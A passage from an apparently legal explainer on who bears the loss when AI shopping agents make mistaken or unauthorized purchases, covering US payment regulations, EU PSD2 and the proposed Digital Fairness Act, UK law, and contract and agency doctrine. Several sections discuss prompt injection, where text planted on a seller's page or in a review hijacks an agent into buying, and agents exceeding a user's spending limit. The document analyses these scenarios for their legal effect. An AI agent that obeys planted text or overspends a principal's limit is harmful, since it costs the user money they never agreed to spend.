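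During a longer investigation of a $110 shoe purchase, the bank would have to credit the customer at least $60, because it may hold back up to $50 if it reasonably believes an unauthorized transfer occurred. If it then finds no error, it can take the credit back. It must explain its findings in writing and, if the customer asks, provide the documents it relied on. Those documents might show an agent's user what the merchant recorded, but the bank may have no copy of the instruction to the agent.

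The bank can't make the customer contact the merchant first, and it has to look at the facts of the dispute. In a 2019 case, the CFPB found that an institution had acted unlawfully by rejecting disputes simply because the customer had bought from the same merchant before. This could matter for agents, which will often use shops where the user already has an account. Banks still get these procedures wrong, according to *Error Resolution and Liability Limitations Under Regulations E and Z*, an article in the Federal Reserve publication Consumer Compliance Outlook.

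Errors include "incorrect" transfers as well as unauthorized ones, and Lande raises the possibility that an agent's mistake could make a transfer incorrect. The commentary suggests a narrower meaning. When a customer disputes a card payment at a shop, the bank may ask for the sales receipt to check that the transfer matches the amount of the purchase. If an agent agreed to pay $165 and the shop charged that amount, the transfer matches the receipt, even though the user set a limit of $120. The list of errors doesn't include goods that are the wrong size, late or disappointing.

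### Why a bank can't contract out of Regulation E

The U.S. Code's *§1693l. Waiver of rights* (2024) prohibits any agreement that waives a consumer's rights under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act. A contract can give the consumer more protection, and a consumer can give up a claim when settling an actual dispute. But a bank can't set a $1,000 limit on the consumer's liability where the law sets $50, and a private payment network's rules can't reduce the consumer's rights either.

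This restricts bank terms that treat every agent payment as authorized, like those described in PYMNTS's *Wells Fargo Tells Customers They Are Responsible for AI Agents* (2026). Such a term changes little when the furnished-device exception already makes the user liable, and it can't authorize a payment that the statute would treat as unauthorized. A term that keeps customers liable for an agent's payments after they have told the bank to stop those payments would be hard to defend, because under the statute that notice ends the exception.

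A bank might claim that its terms merely record the authority the customer gave. There is some room for this claim under the CFPB's guidance, which recognizes that a customer may have given a third party actual authority. But whether a customer gave an agent authority to spend $165 depends on their dealings with each other, and a general clause in a bank's terms is weak evidence of those. The bank must also give at least 21 days' written notice before changing the disclosed terms in a way that increases the customer's liability, unless it needs to make the change immediately for security.

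### Credit cards

Regulation Z similarly defines unauthorized use of a credit card as use by someone other than the cardholder who lacks "actual, implied, or apparent authority", where the cardholder receives no benefit. The cardholder owes at most $50 or the amount of unauthorized spending before the issuer was notified, whichever is less. As with debit cards, the issuer has to prove that the use was authorized.

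Apparent authority is the power to bind someone who has led others to believe that permission existed. Including it makes the test for credit cards broader in one respect. An agent that has the user's card, name and address may look authorized to a shop even if the user privately told it to spend no more than $120. Goodwin writes that this standard "arguably" covers an agent that exceeds its actual permission. Whether the authority existed depends on state law, so courts in different states could reach different answers about the same agent.

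Regulation Z's definition has no furnished-device exception, but its official commentary reaches much the same result by relying on the authority the cardholder gave. If someone who was given the card, such as a family member or co-worker, exceeds the permission that came with it, the cardholder is liable unless they have told the issuer that this person may no longer use the card. The difficulty over the word "person" therefore arises here in almost the same form.

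An issuer can charge a cardholder up to $50 for an unauthorized purchase, but only if it has provided some way to identify the authorized user. Under the commentary, a card number typed into a website isn't enough, even with the expiry date and security code, so cardholders owe nothing for many unauthorized online purchases. An issuer might argue that a payment token unlocked by a fingerprint does identify the user, but that evidence would also make it harder for the user to deny giving permission.

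Some case law supports the benefit test. In *Citibank v. Gifesman*, a 2001 Connecticut case that the Consumer Bankers Association cites, a cardholder had received $25 a month for letting someone else be a secondary user of the account. The appeals court held that he couldn't claim unauthorized use because he had benefited. If a small monthly payment is a benefit, a new pair of shoes might be one too. The argument is weaker if the shoes don't fit or the user returns them unworn, and one state court's decision about a human user leaves much open to dispute.

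Credit cardholders also have remedies that don't depend on whether the purchase was authorized. Section 1026.13 treats a charge as a billing error if the cardholder didn't accept the goods or the merchant didn't deliver them as agreed. Under the commentary, this covers late delivery and delivery of the wrong goods or quantity, but not complaints about the quality of goods the cardholder has accepted. The cardholder has to write to the issuer within 60 days of the first statement showing the charge, but needn't approach the merchant first. The issuer must resolve the dispute within two billing cycles, and in no more than 90 days. Until then, the cardholder can withhold the disputed amount.

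For an agent's purchase, much depends on what "as agreed" means. If the agent ordered size 8 shoes and the shop sent size 8, the shop delivered what the order specified. The user would have to show either that the agent's order didn't bind them, which is a matter of contract and agency law, or that they never accepted the shoes. Goodwin warns merchants to expect users who dislike an agent's choice to describe the problem as one of acceptance or delivery. The issuer might credit such a user after investigating, and in practice the merchant would bear the loss.

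A separate rule, section 1026.12(c), lets a cardholder raise against the card issuer many of the claims they have against the merchant, but not tort claims such as negligence. The cardholder must first try in good faith to resolve the dispute with the merchant. The purchase must generally exceed $50 and have taken place in the cardholder's home state or within 100 miles of their address. State law determines where an online purchase took place. The right covers only the unpaid part of the price, so a cardholder who pays the bill automatically may lose this protection.

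This rule helps the user when a seller has broken its promises, but not when an honest seller fills an agent's mistaken order, because the user then has no claim against the seller.

### Business accounts

Regulation E protects natural persons' accounts that are used mainly for personal, family or household purposes. It does not cover a company whose agent buys inventory with money from a business account. If the agent pays by bank transfer, the main law is Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which every state has adopted in nearly identical form.

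Under Article 4A, a bank and its customer can agree on a commercially reasonable security procedure for checking payment orders. If the bank follows it in good faith, an order generally binds the customer even when no one authorized it. An agent that passes the checks can therefore commit a company to a mistaken payment, and the company's best protection is to negotiate limits with the bank beforehand. Article 4A doesn't govern card purchases. Regulation Z's limit on liability for unauthorized use covers business credit cards too, although an organization with 10 or more employee cards from one issuer can agree to greater liability.

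### The four shoe purchases under both laws

In the earlier example, a user asked for one pair of size 9 running shoes for at most $120, including delivery. In the table below, the user gave the agent the card, reports the problem promptly and hasn't yet paid the credit card bill. The amounts leave out returns to the shop and chargebacks under card network rules, either of which could reduce the loss to zero. "Likely" means the result that best fits the regulations and their commentary, and "best case" means the result if the user's strongest argument succeeds.

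| Case | Debit card, likely loss | Debit card, best case | Credit card, likely loss | Credit card, best case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: wrong size for $110 | $110 | $0–50 | $110 | $0 |
| B: $165, over the limit | $165 | $0–50 | $165 | $0–50 |
| C: $110 after the user told only the agent to stop | $110 | $0–50 | $110 | $0–50 |
| C: $110 after the user told the bank as well | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| D: $118, false product description | $118 | $0–50 | $0 | $0 |
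| D: $118, text planted to hijack the agent | $118 | $0–50 | $118 | $0–50 |

No court or regulator has settled any of the table's answers for A, B, the first version of C or the hijacked agent in D. In A, the user must argue either that permission to buy shoes covered only size 9 or, if they paid by credit card, that they never accepted the pair that arrived. The second argument is better because it doesn't require a court to decide what an AI agent is.

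In B, the agent plainly exceeded its authority, but so does the relative in the official commentary. The user probably loses the full $165, not just the $45 over the limit, because Regulation E classifies each transfer as a whole as authorized or unauthorized.

The second version of C is the clearest. Both regulations let the user end another person's permission by telling the bank or issuer, and the user can be liable only for unauthorized spending before that notice. The bank could still argue that software isn't a person whose permission the user can withdraw, or that the user benefited from the shoes. Neither argument looks strong if the user gave clear notice and returns the shoes. The bank may also be unable to distinguish the agent's payments from the user's own when both use the same card number. A user who wants to be sure can ask for a new number.

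If the seller's description is false and the shoes differ from what the seller promised, the credit card rule on goods not delivered as agreed should apply whether a person or an agent read the page. Debit card users have no matching right under Regulation E and would have to argue that the seller obtained the card details by fraud.

Credit card users may have a slightly better argument than debit card users that a purchase was unauthorized when planted text hijacks the agent. Regulation E's commentary covers a person who obtained the access device through fraud, which an attacker using prompt injection may never do. Regulation Z's commentary also covers a person who "otherwise initiated the transaction" through fraud. An attacker who never sees the card but causes the agent to use it fits that description fairly well.

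## European and British rules on payment consent and refunds

Under Article 64 of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2015/2366 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2015), usually called PSD2, a payment is authorized only if the payer consented to it. PSD2 covers debit cards, credit cards and bank transfers, and it doesn't mention AI agents. Unlike Regulation E in the United States, it has no exception that makes users liable for whatever someone does with a card they handed over.

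The payer and the bank agree beforehand what form consent takes, such as a PIN or a fingerprint in the bank's app. The payer can also give consent through the merchant, and can consent once to a series of payments.

Suppose the user in the running-shoe example lives in Dublin and the sums are in euros. In case A, the agent orders the wrong size for €110. The bank will probably treat the payment as authorized, because the user consented to pay that sum for shoes and the size has little bearing on consent under payment law.

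The outcome of Case B, where the agent pays €165 despite a €120 limit, depends on what the user and the bank agreed. If they agreed that the agent's payment token expresses consent up to €120, the user did not consent to this payment. If they agreed only that using the token counts as consent, the bank can argue that the limit was a private matter between the user and the software.

In case C, the user has changed their mind. A payer can withdraw consent to a series of payments, and any later payment in the series is then unauthorized. PSD2 doesn't specify whether telling the agent is enough to withdraw consent. A bank that wasn't told would surely say it isn't, so a careful user would tell both the agent and the bank.

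### Proof, refunds and the user's share

If the user denies authorizing a payment, Article 72 requires the bank to prove that it authenticated the payment and recorded it accurately, and that no technical fault affected it. Even then, a record that someone used the card isn't necessarily enough to prove that the payer authorized the payment. This should help users of agents, because a log of a valid token doesn't show what the user told the agent to do. A mandate signed by the user would be much better evidence.

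Under Article 73, the bank must refund an unauthorized payment by the end of the business day after it learns of the problem, unless it has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud and reports them in writing to the national authority. The user must report the payment without undue delay and within 13 months.

Under Article 74, the user may have to bear up to €50 of the loss if someone used a lost, stolen or misappropriated card or other payment instrument, but nothing if the user couldn't have known it was missing or misappropriated before the payment. Once the user has notified the bank, they owe nothing for later payments unless they acted fraudulently.

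However, a user who breaks the duties that come with the card, intentionally or through gross negligence, bears the whole loss, though the bank has to supply the evidence. One duty is to take reasonable steps to keep security credentials safe, so a bank could use this rule against someone who shared them with an agent. PSD2's preamble describes gross negligence as a significant degree of carelessness, such as keeping a PIN beside the card in an openly readable form. Typing an online banking password into an unknown agent might qualify, but using a token that the bank itself supports for agents almost certainly wouldn't.

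If the bank didn't require strong customer authentication, even a grossly negligent user owes nothing for an unauthorized payment.

### Why an unknown price is a problem

Strong customer authentication requires two independent proofs of identity from different categories: something the user knows, has or is. A password and a phone would qualify, as would a phone and a fingerprint. Under Article 97 of the European Union directive, a bank must apply it when the payer accesses a payment account online, initiates an electronic payment, or takes any other remote action that carries a risk of fraud.

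The requirement seems to be effective against the fraud it was meant to stop. Banque de France's *Joint EBA-ECB report on payment fraud* (2025) puts fraud at around 0.002% of the value of payments in the European Economic Area in 2024, or €4.2 billion. But criminals increasingly manipulate payers into making the payment themselves. Planted text could have the same effect if it fools an agent into proposing a bad purchase and the user approves it with a fingerprint.

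For remote payments, the authentication also needs "dynamic linking" to a specific amount and payee. The bank tells the payer both and generates a code that is valid only for that amount and payee.

Linking the authentication code to an amount and payee suits a human-present purchase, where the agent has already filled the basket and the user can see the shop and the total. It works poorly for a human-not-present purchase. For example, a user might tell an agent on Monday to buy the shoes when the price drops below €120, and on Thursday the agent finds a pair for €112 at a shop the user has never heard of. On Monday there was no exact amount or payee to link the code to.

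The detailed rules already include a partial fix, which hotels and car rental companies use. When the final price of a card purchase is unknown, the payer can agree to have an exact sum blocked, and the authentication code is linked to that sum. The user could therefore authenticate a €120 block on Monday, but the bank would still need to know which shop was to be paid.

### Three ways to complete the purchase

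**The agent can ask the user at checkout.** It finds the €112 pair and sends a notification, and the user authenticates that payment. This is legally the simplest route, but it makes the purchase human-present, and the shoes may sell out while the user is asleep.

Some payments by an agent may qualify for an exemption from strong authentication, though banks don't have to apply it. Remote payments of up to €30 can qualify, subject to a limit on either their total (€100) or their number (five) since the last authentication. Users can also put a merchant on a list of trusted payees, which would suit an agent that reorders from the same grocer. Repeated payments of the same amount to the same payee can qualify as well.

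A €112 pair of shoes is more likely to need the exemption for low-risk payments. For remote card payments, its ceiling depends on the provider's fraud rate:

| Highest permitted fraud rate | Largest payment exempted |
|---|---|
| 0.13% | €100 |
| 0.06% | €250 |
| 0.01% | €500 |

The provider would therefore need a fraud rate of 0.06% or less. It must also check for unusual spending, devices or locations. An agent that shops from a data centre at 4 a.m. could easily fail that check, even when it is following the user's instructions.

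Article 97 applies when the payer initiates a payment, so one option is for the merchant to initiate it instead. If the user has authenticated an agreement that lets a merchant charge the card later, the merchant can make those charges without the user's involvement. Many subscriptions work this way. The arrangement suits an agent tied to one shop much better than one that searches the whole web, where the user has no earlier agreement with the shop the agent picks. The agent's developer could become the merchant, charging the user and then paying the shop, but it would also take on a seller's obligations.

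It is also debatable whether the merchant initiates a payment when the user's own agent presses "buy". If a court decided that the user had initiated it through the agent, strong authentication would apply after all.

### When the final amount is a surprise

PSD2 also entitles users to refunds of some payments they authorized. Under Article 76, a payer can recover a payment initiated by or through the merchant, which includes card payments, if the authorization didn't specify the exact amount and the amount charged was more than the payer could reasonably have expected, given their previous spending, their contract with the bank and the circumstances.

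In case B, much depends on how the agent paid. If it went through a normal checkout showing €165, the bank will argue that the authorization did specify an exact amount. The user would have to answer that the agent had no power to agree to that amount, which is in effect an argument that the payment was unauthorized.

The user's position is better if the shop charged a stored card under an earlier agreement that named no price. "At most €120" sets a ceiling, not an exact amount, so the first condition for a refund is met. The written limit is also good evidence of what the user expected to pay. An explicit instruction for this purchase should count for more than the €160 the same user spent on running shoes last spring, if the bank raises it. The bank can require the user to prove both conditions, so the user needs a record of the instruction.

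If the claim succeeds, the bank refunds the full €165, not just the extra €45. The user may still owe the shop for the shoes unless the user returns them. Under Article 77, the user has eight weeks from the debit to request a refund, and the bank then has ten business days to pay it or explain why it refuses. The bank's contract can exclude this refund right if the user gave consent directly to the bank and, where applicable, had at least four weeks' notice of the payment.

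Case A gets no help from Article 76, since €110 is about what the user expected to pay.

### The coming Payment Services Regulation

A new Payment Services Regulation will replace much of PSD2 with rules that apply directly in every member state. Parliament and the member states agreed on it in November 2025. Agence Europe's *MEPs in committee approve European Parliament/EU Council agreement on payment services reform* (2026) reports that the Parliament's economic committee approved the agreement by 50 votes to 2 on May 5, 2026.

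According to Mondaq's *PSD3 and PSR final compromise texts published*, most of the PSR will apply 21 months after it enters into force. Given the date of the committee vote, those rules can't apply before 2028, so for now PSD2 governs purchases by agents.

The agreed text strengthens banks' duty to monitor payments and links refunds to failures in that duty. This might help a user whose hijacked agent made purchases that looked nothing like the user's own. The Commission's 2023 proposal also included an unconditional refund right for payments initiated by merchants, like the one for direct debits. If the final regulation keeps that right, a user whose stored card was charged €165 by a shop could get a refund without proving what they had expected to pay.

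The European Banking Authority, which drafts the technical standards on authentication, appears not to have explained how they apply to AI agents. Regulation Tomorrow's *EBA factsheet AI Act implications for the EU banking and payments sector* describes a November 2025 document in which the authority saw no immediate need for new guidelines. That document covered how the AI Act fits with banking law, so it does not resolve how dynamic linking applies to AI agents.

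### The Digital Fairness Act proposal

The first EU rules written for shopping agents would come from consumer law. The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), proposed on November 11, would replace the EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices and apply 12 months after entering into force. Parliament and the member states have yet to take positions, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026).

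Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), written by the law firm William Fry, explains the central provision, Article 26, which covers companies that offer consumers software that can enter into contracts for them, whether a shop's own assistant or an independent agent. On first use, the consumer would have to choose whether to confirm every contract, only those that meet criteria such as a maximum price, or none. They could change the setting at any time.

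Dolejš adds in *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act* that the company would have to confirm the choice in a form the consumer can keep. Whenever the agent asks for consent, it would first have to give the price and the merchant's identity. The definition may cover simple tools that follow fixed rules, and it includes agents whose users approve every purchase. It's unclear whether a product like Muse, which always requires approval, would have to offer the other two settings.

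Under the toughest clause, an agent whose provider is paid for proposing a contract, or has another conflict of interest with the merchant, must disclose this and ask for confirmation, even if the consumer has turned confirmation off. An agent funded by commissions would therefore have to keep asking for confirmation, while one funded by subscriptions could buy on its own. The clause wouldn't cover every kind of steering, because the agent's provider may receive nothing when a shop's "Overall Pick" badge leads the agent to pay more.

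Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues (2026) give early academic reactions to the proposal in *Digitalregeln*. Christoph Busch, a law professor at Osnabrück, thinks it fills a gap left by the AI Act and the Digital Services Act. The Commission's impact assessment draws on his work on agents, so he isn't a detached judge, but he is right that neither act sets rules for buying on a consumer's behalf.

Under the proposal, if the user in case B had required confirmation above €120, the agent should ask before paying €165. If it didn't ask, the provider might have broken Article 26, and any breach would automatically count as an unfair commercial practice. The Commission could fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover for certain widespread infringements.

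But Article 26 excludes financial services, and if a consumer turned off confirmation under it, the bank would still have a separate duty to authenticate. A purchase that needs no confirmation under consumer law could still require a fingerprint under payment law.

### Britain

The United Kingdom put PSD2 into its own law through the Payment Services Regulations 2017, before leaving the EU, and its main rules still closely match the EU's.

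| Rule | EU directive | UK regulations |
|---|---|---|
| A payment needs the payer's consent | Article 64 | Regulation 67 |
| The bank must prove authentication | Article 72 | Regulation 75 |
| Prompt refund of unauthorized payments | Article 73 | Regulation 76 |
| Payer's usual maximum share | Article 74: €50 | Regulation 77: £35 |
| Refund when the amount wasn't fixed | Articles 76–77 | Regulations 79–80 |
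| Strong customer authentication | Article 97 | Regulation 100 |

Credit cards also come under the Consumer Credit Act 1974. Section 83 protects a cardholder from losses caused by another person, unless that person is acting as the cardholder's legal agent or the law treats them as one. As with the American rules, it is unclear whether this covers losses caused by an AI agent, because software may not be a "person".

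Section 75 of the same act is more useful when the seller is at fault. If the buyer has a claim against the merchant for misrepresentation or breach of contract, the card issuer is jointly liable, provided the item's cash price is more than £100 and no more than £30,000. In case D, a false description of £118 shoes could support a claim against the issuer for the full loss. Shoes priced at £98 plus £20 delivery probably wouldn't qualify. Like the American rule on claims against the seller, section 75 doesn't help in case A.

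Section 75 protection also depends on the arrangement between the card issuer and the merchant. If a wallet charges the user's credit card and then pays the shop with a one-time card of its own, the issuer could argue that it financed a payment to the wallet rather than a purchase from the shop. A token that stands in for the original card is less likely to cause this problem.

British regulators are still gathering opinions on agentic AI. The law firm Linklaters notes that the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, whose members include the Financial Conduct Authority and the Competition and Markets Authority, opened a call for views on the subject. The call creates no new duties, but existing ones still apply. Since April 2025, the Competition and Markets Authority has been able to fine companies up to 10% of worldwide turnover for breaking consumer law.

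### Sending the shoes back

When an agent orders the wrong size, the best remedy in both the EU and Britain comes from consumer law rather than payment law. A consumer who buys from a business at a distance can usually withdraw within 14 days without giving a reason, under the Consumer Rights Directive of 2011 in the EU and the Consumer Contracts Regulations 2013 in Britain. In its *Checklist Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the European consumer organization BEUC calls on businesses to respect this right for in-app purchases too.

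For goods, the 14-day withdrawal period starts on delivery, so a user who first sees the shoes when they arrive can still cancel. After telling the shop, the user has another 14 days to send them back. The shop refunds the price and standard delivery, but the user often pays the return postage. The user can try the shoes on indoors, but running in them may reduce the refund. Since June 2026, EU businesses that sell through a website or app have had to provide an online withdrawal function.

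Linklaters asks how cooling-off periods apply to purchases by agents. The current rules make no exception to the right of withdrawal for orders placed by software, and the recitals of the proposed Digital Fairness Act confirm that using an agent doesn't waive consumer rights. The user in case A can therefore withdraw and pay only the return postage. The user can also return the €165 pair this way, without having to show what the agent was allowed to spend.

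The right to cancel would not cover some of the recorded mistakes. Food that spoils quickly is exempt, which probably includes Fowler's dozen eggs and Smith's 72. Hotel rooms for specific dates and goods made to order are also exempt. Buyers of digital content lose the right once the download or streaming starts, if they expressly agreed to that and acknowledged that they would lose it. In a case like the reported $8,000 purchase of courses, the agent may have given that agreement itself, and a court would have to decide whether the consumer had agreed.

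## When an agent's purchase binds the buyer, the seller and the developer

If an agent pays $165 for shoes despite a $120 limit and the bank refunds the money, the user has the shoes and may still owe the shop $165. Payment law determines whether the bank must return the money, but not whether the user bought the shoes, which is a matter of contract law.

Even if a bank rightly refuses a refund because the user authorized the payment, the shop may still have to return the money because the sale didn't bind the user or the user cancelled it in time.

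### When a person buys for someone else

The law on buying through another person is old and fairly settled. Suppose a user sends their sister to a shop to buy size 9 running shoes for at most $120. She has actual authority, which is the permission the user gave her, as she reasonably understands it. If she pays $110 for a size 9 pair, the sale binds the user and the shop.

If the user's sister agrees to pay $165 for shoes when the user privately set a limit of $120, she exceeds her actual authority. The sale may still bind the user through apparent authority, depending on what the user led the shop to believe. If the user had phoned ahead to say that the sister would choose the shoes, the shop could rely on the call, and the private limit wouldn't matter. The sister can't create apparent authority just by claiming to have permission.

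A user can also approve an unauthorized purchase afterwards, which lawyers call ratification. Keeping the goods can count as approval if the user knows how the purchase came about. A user who has seen the $165 receipt and wears the shoes to work has probably ratified the sale at the full price, because a user cannot ratify only $120 of it.

The sister may have to pay as well. If the sale binds the user, she owes the user compensation for ignoring the limit. If it doesn't, the shop can claim its loss from her, because anyone who makes a contract on someone else's behalf implicitly promises that they have permission.

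### Why software doesn't fit

American courts often take these rules from the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of case law that the American Law Institute published in 2006. According to its commentary, a computer program is legally an instrument of the person who uses it and can't be an agent. If the program malfunctions, even in a way that neither its designer nor its user anticipated, the legal consequences for the user are the same as for any other faulty instrument.

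On this view, the user placed the order with the shop, using software to do it. The $120 limit is a private setting in the user's tool, and the shop can demand $165 without showing that the user led it to believe the purchase was authorized. This leaves the user worse off than if the sister had placed the order, because she could bind the user only with actual or apparent authority. The software also has no money to compensate anyone.

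In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* (2026), the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit called a shopping agent made by the AI company Perplexity "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The court was interpreting a law against computer hacking and stressed that it wasn't creating a general regime for AI agents.

The Restatement's commentary dates from a time when most programs followed fixed rules. An AI agent interprets an instruction and chooses how to carry it out, which makes it more like the sister, so a court might apply the rules of agency by analogy. This would probably not change many results, because an agent with the user's card and address looks authorized to most shops. The analogy would help the user mainly when the shop knew of the limit and took the order anyway.

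### Statutes on automated contracts

Under Section 14 of the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model law for American states, two programs can form a contract without any individual being aware of what they did, and a program and a person can also form one. The District of Columbia and every state except New York have adopted the act, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*.

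The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 has a similar clause, which also applies in New York to transactions that affect interstate commerce. A contract doesn't lose legal effect solely because an electronic agent helped form it, as long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". The act doesn't define when an action is attributable, so a court would probably return to the idea that software is the user's tool.

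Section 10 of the uniform act lets an individual escape some mistaken orders. The version in the New Jersey Statutes covers a mistake an individual makes while using another person's program, if the program gave no chance to prevent or correct it. If a shopper types 11 pairs of shoes instead of 1, and the shop's website takes the order without a review page, the shopper can cancel. To do so, the shopper must promptly tell the shop, not use the shoes, and follow the shop's reasonable instructions for returning them. Under the D.C. Code (2001), the parties can't vary this rule by agreement, so a shop can't remove it in its terms.

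The rule protects a person who makes a mistake when dealing with someone else's machine, but it doesn't plainly cover a mistake by the buyer's own machine. When an AI agent picks size 8 from a shop's menu by mistake, no individual has made an error in dealing with the shop's software. The user could argue that the agent is only a tool, so its mistake is the user's own. That argument has some logic, since the shop relies on the same idea to hold the user to the order. Even so, the rule might not help the user, because most shops show a review page before payment, and an agent that clicked past it had an opportunity to correct the error.

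A user who mistypes an instruction to ChatGPT has made an error in dealing with another company's program, but that company isn't the seller. The rule seems to assume that the program belongs to the other party to the sale.

Another part of section 10 might become more useful. Under the West Virginia Code's *Effect of change or error*, if two parties agree on a security procedure for detecting errors and only one follows it, that party can escape an error the other would have caught by following it too. A user and a shop could agree to check every order against a signed spending limit. If the shop skipped the check, the user would have an argument for cancelling the $165 order. That argument has a weakness, because this part covers errors in transmission between the parties, and the agent made its bad choice before it sent anything.

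The newest text is the Model Law on Automated Contracting, which the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted in 2024. It has no force until a country enacts it. The accompanying guide calls automated systems tools with no independent will (UNCITRAL, 2025). The law attributes a system's actions according to any procedure the parties agreed on. If they agreed on none, it attributes the actions to the person who used the system to carry them out. To identify that person, a court can consider who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. That person can't avoid attribution just because the result was unexpected.

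Under the optional Article 8, the other party can't rely on an automated action if the user couldn't reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user didn't expect it. An order for 400 pairs of running shoes to a private flat might meet both conditions, but an order for a single pair in size 8 wouldn't, because the shop would have no reason to think anything was wrong. A shop could argue that anyone who uses a language model should expect odd results, although the guide's test is what a party could reasonably have expected from the particular transaction.

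The parties can agree to depart from Article 8, which they cannot do with the American error rule, so a shop might exclude it in its standard terms unless consumer law prevents that. The European Law Institute, a private body that drafts model laws, adopted rules on digital assistants for consumer contracts in 2025. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner are now drafting terms for companies (*ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*, 2026).

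### Whose knowledge counts

The ordinary law of mistake applies to cases the special rules don't cover. A contract usually remains binding despite one side's mistake, unless the other side knew about it or, in some legal systems, should have known. When programs trade, it isn't obvious whose knowledge to examine.

The leading case is *Quoine v B2C2*, which the Singapore Court of Appeal decided in 2020. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it with a program. In April 2017 a fault at Quoine left the market with very few orders. B2C2's program then used a preset price of 10 bitcoin for one ether, about 250 times the market rate. Quoine's software, which was closing the positions of customers who seemed to be short of collateral, bought ether for them at that price. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

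Quoine argued that the trades were void because nobody would knowingly pay 250 times the market price. The majority considered what the programmer of B2C2's software knew from the time he wrote it until the trades took place, since the program did only what he had told it to do. He had chosen the 10-bitcoin price to protect B2C2 when market data ran short and hadn't set out to exploit anyone's mistake, so Quoine lost on this point. The majority also thought that the customers had been mistaken about how the platform would work rather than about the terms of a trade.

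One judge, Jonathan Mance, dissented. He would have asked whether a reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have realized at once that something had gone badly wrong.

Suppose a shop accidentally lists $110 shoes at $11 and an agent buys them overnight. Human buyers who know about such an error may be unable to enforce the sale. In an earlier Singapore case, the courts refused to enforce orders for laser printers worth S$3,854 that a website had listed at S$66, because the buyers knew the price was wrong. Unlike those buyers, the shopping agent's user was asleep and did not know about the error.

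The majority's test in *Quoine* is hard to apply here because the developer's engineers never thought about these shoes, and the test relied on the program being deterministic (the same input always produces the same output). A court could instead examine what the user knew. The instruction "buy when the price drops below $120" shows no plan to exploit errors, while "find pricing mistakes and order as many as you can" does.

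The agent's log might also matter, because a language model can write before it buys that $11 looks like a pricing error. If a human representative had noticed this, agency law would normally treat the buyer as knowing it too. But if the agent is merely a tool, it has no knowledge to pass on. Mance's test seems better suited to AI agents, because a court can ask what a reasonable person would have thought of the price without deciding what a model knows. In practice, many shops reserve the right to refuse an order until they ship it, so they can often cancel without relying on the doctrine of mistake.

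The agent can also accept a price that is too high. Under general American contract law, a buyer who didn't take on the risk of a mistake can sometimes get out of a contract because of it. Enforcing the contract must be unconscionable, or the seller must have caused the mistake or had reason to know of it. A user whose agent paid $1,100 for $110 shoes has an argument, though a shop will say that people who delegate their shopping accept some risk. If the agent paid $165 despite a $120 limit, the argument is weak, because the price is unremarkable and the shop didn't know about the limit. If the agent had sent the shop a signed record of the limit, the shop would have had reason to know of the mistake.

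The same reasoning probably makes an order for the wrong size binding, subject to any right to return it. It also covers a purchase made after the user told only the agent to stop, since the shop couldn't have known. If the seller's page contained a false description or a planted instruction, the user has a good case for undoing the sale. A seller who treats the agent's order as the user's own act can hardly object that no human read the page. If a stranger planted the text, say in a customer review, an honest seller can probably keep the sale.

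Sellers can also be liable for what their software does. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot had misinformed a passenger about refunds for bereavement fares. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal disagreed and awarded the passenger about C$650 in damages.

### Claims against the developer

If the sale binds the user and the bank won't refund the payment, the user may try to recover the money from the company that built the agent. UNCITRAL's guide leaves the relationship between the user and that company to other law. According to Goodwin, American payment statutes don't cover it either, so courts will have to decide case by case, based on what the user said, how the agent interpreted it and what records exist.

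The user's simplest claim is for breach of contract, as when a developer promises that its agent will ask before every purchase and the agent buys without asking. Disputes over conditions nobody stated are harder. Goodwin gives the example of an agent that books a flight meeting all the user's stated criteria, but with only one hour to clear customs, recheck the bags and board the next plane. The user would argue that a usable ticket was an implied condition.

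Developers limit these claims in their terms. OpenAI's terms of use from December 2024 capped its liability at the greater of $100 and what the user had paid for the service in the previous 12 months. That cap would cover Fowler's $31.43 grocery order but very little of a purchase like the reported $8,000 of courses. Consumer law can override such caps, especially in Europe. In Britain, a business that sells a service to consumers must provide it with reasonable care and skill, and can't exclude that duty in its terms.

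A user might also argue that the developer, as a company, was their legal agent. The developer would then be in the sister's position and owe compensation for exceeding its instructions. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) describes a case that gives this argument some support. An American court let discrimination claims proceed against Workday, a software company, on the theory that its screening tool acted as an agent of the employers who used it. That was an early ruling about hiring, and the terms set by the developer of a shopping agent are likely to deny any such relationship.

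Negligence claims look less promising. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, whose analysis PYMNTS summarizes, expects claims that developers designed agents badly, left out safeguards or failed to warn users. But American courts often refuse to award damages in negligence or product liability for a purely financial loss, such as the price of unwanted shoes. A California law in force since January 2026, AB 316, prevents developers and users of AI from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm on its own, but a user who sues still needs a valid claim.

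The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive also excludes purely financial loss. It applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, expressly treats software, including AI, as a product, and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of fault. It covers injury, damage to property and the loss of personal data files. A user could therefore have a claim if an agent orders food that triggers their allergy, but not if it orders the wrong shoes. The directive also excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, which may matter for agents like OpenClaw.

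### The in-app purchase cases

Unfair-practice law may fit better. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a business practice that causes consumers substantial injury they can't reasonably avoid, if the practice's benefits don't outweigh the harm. It used this power in 2014 against Apple, Google and Amazon over purchases children made inside mobile apps.

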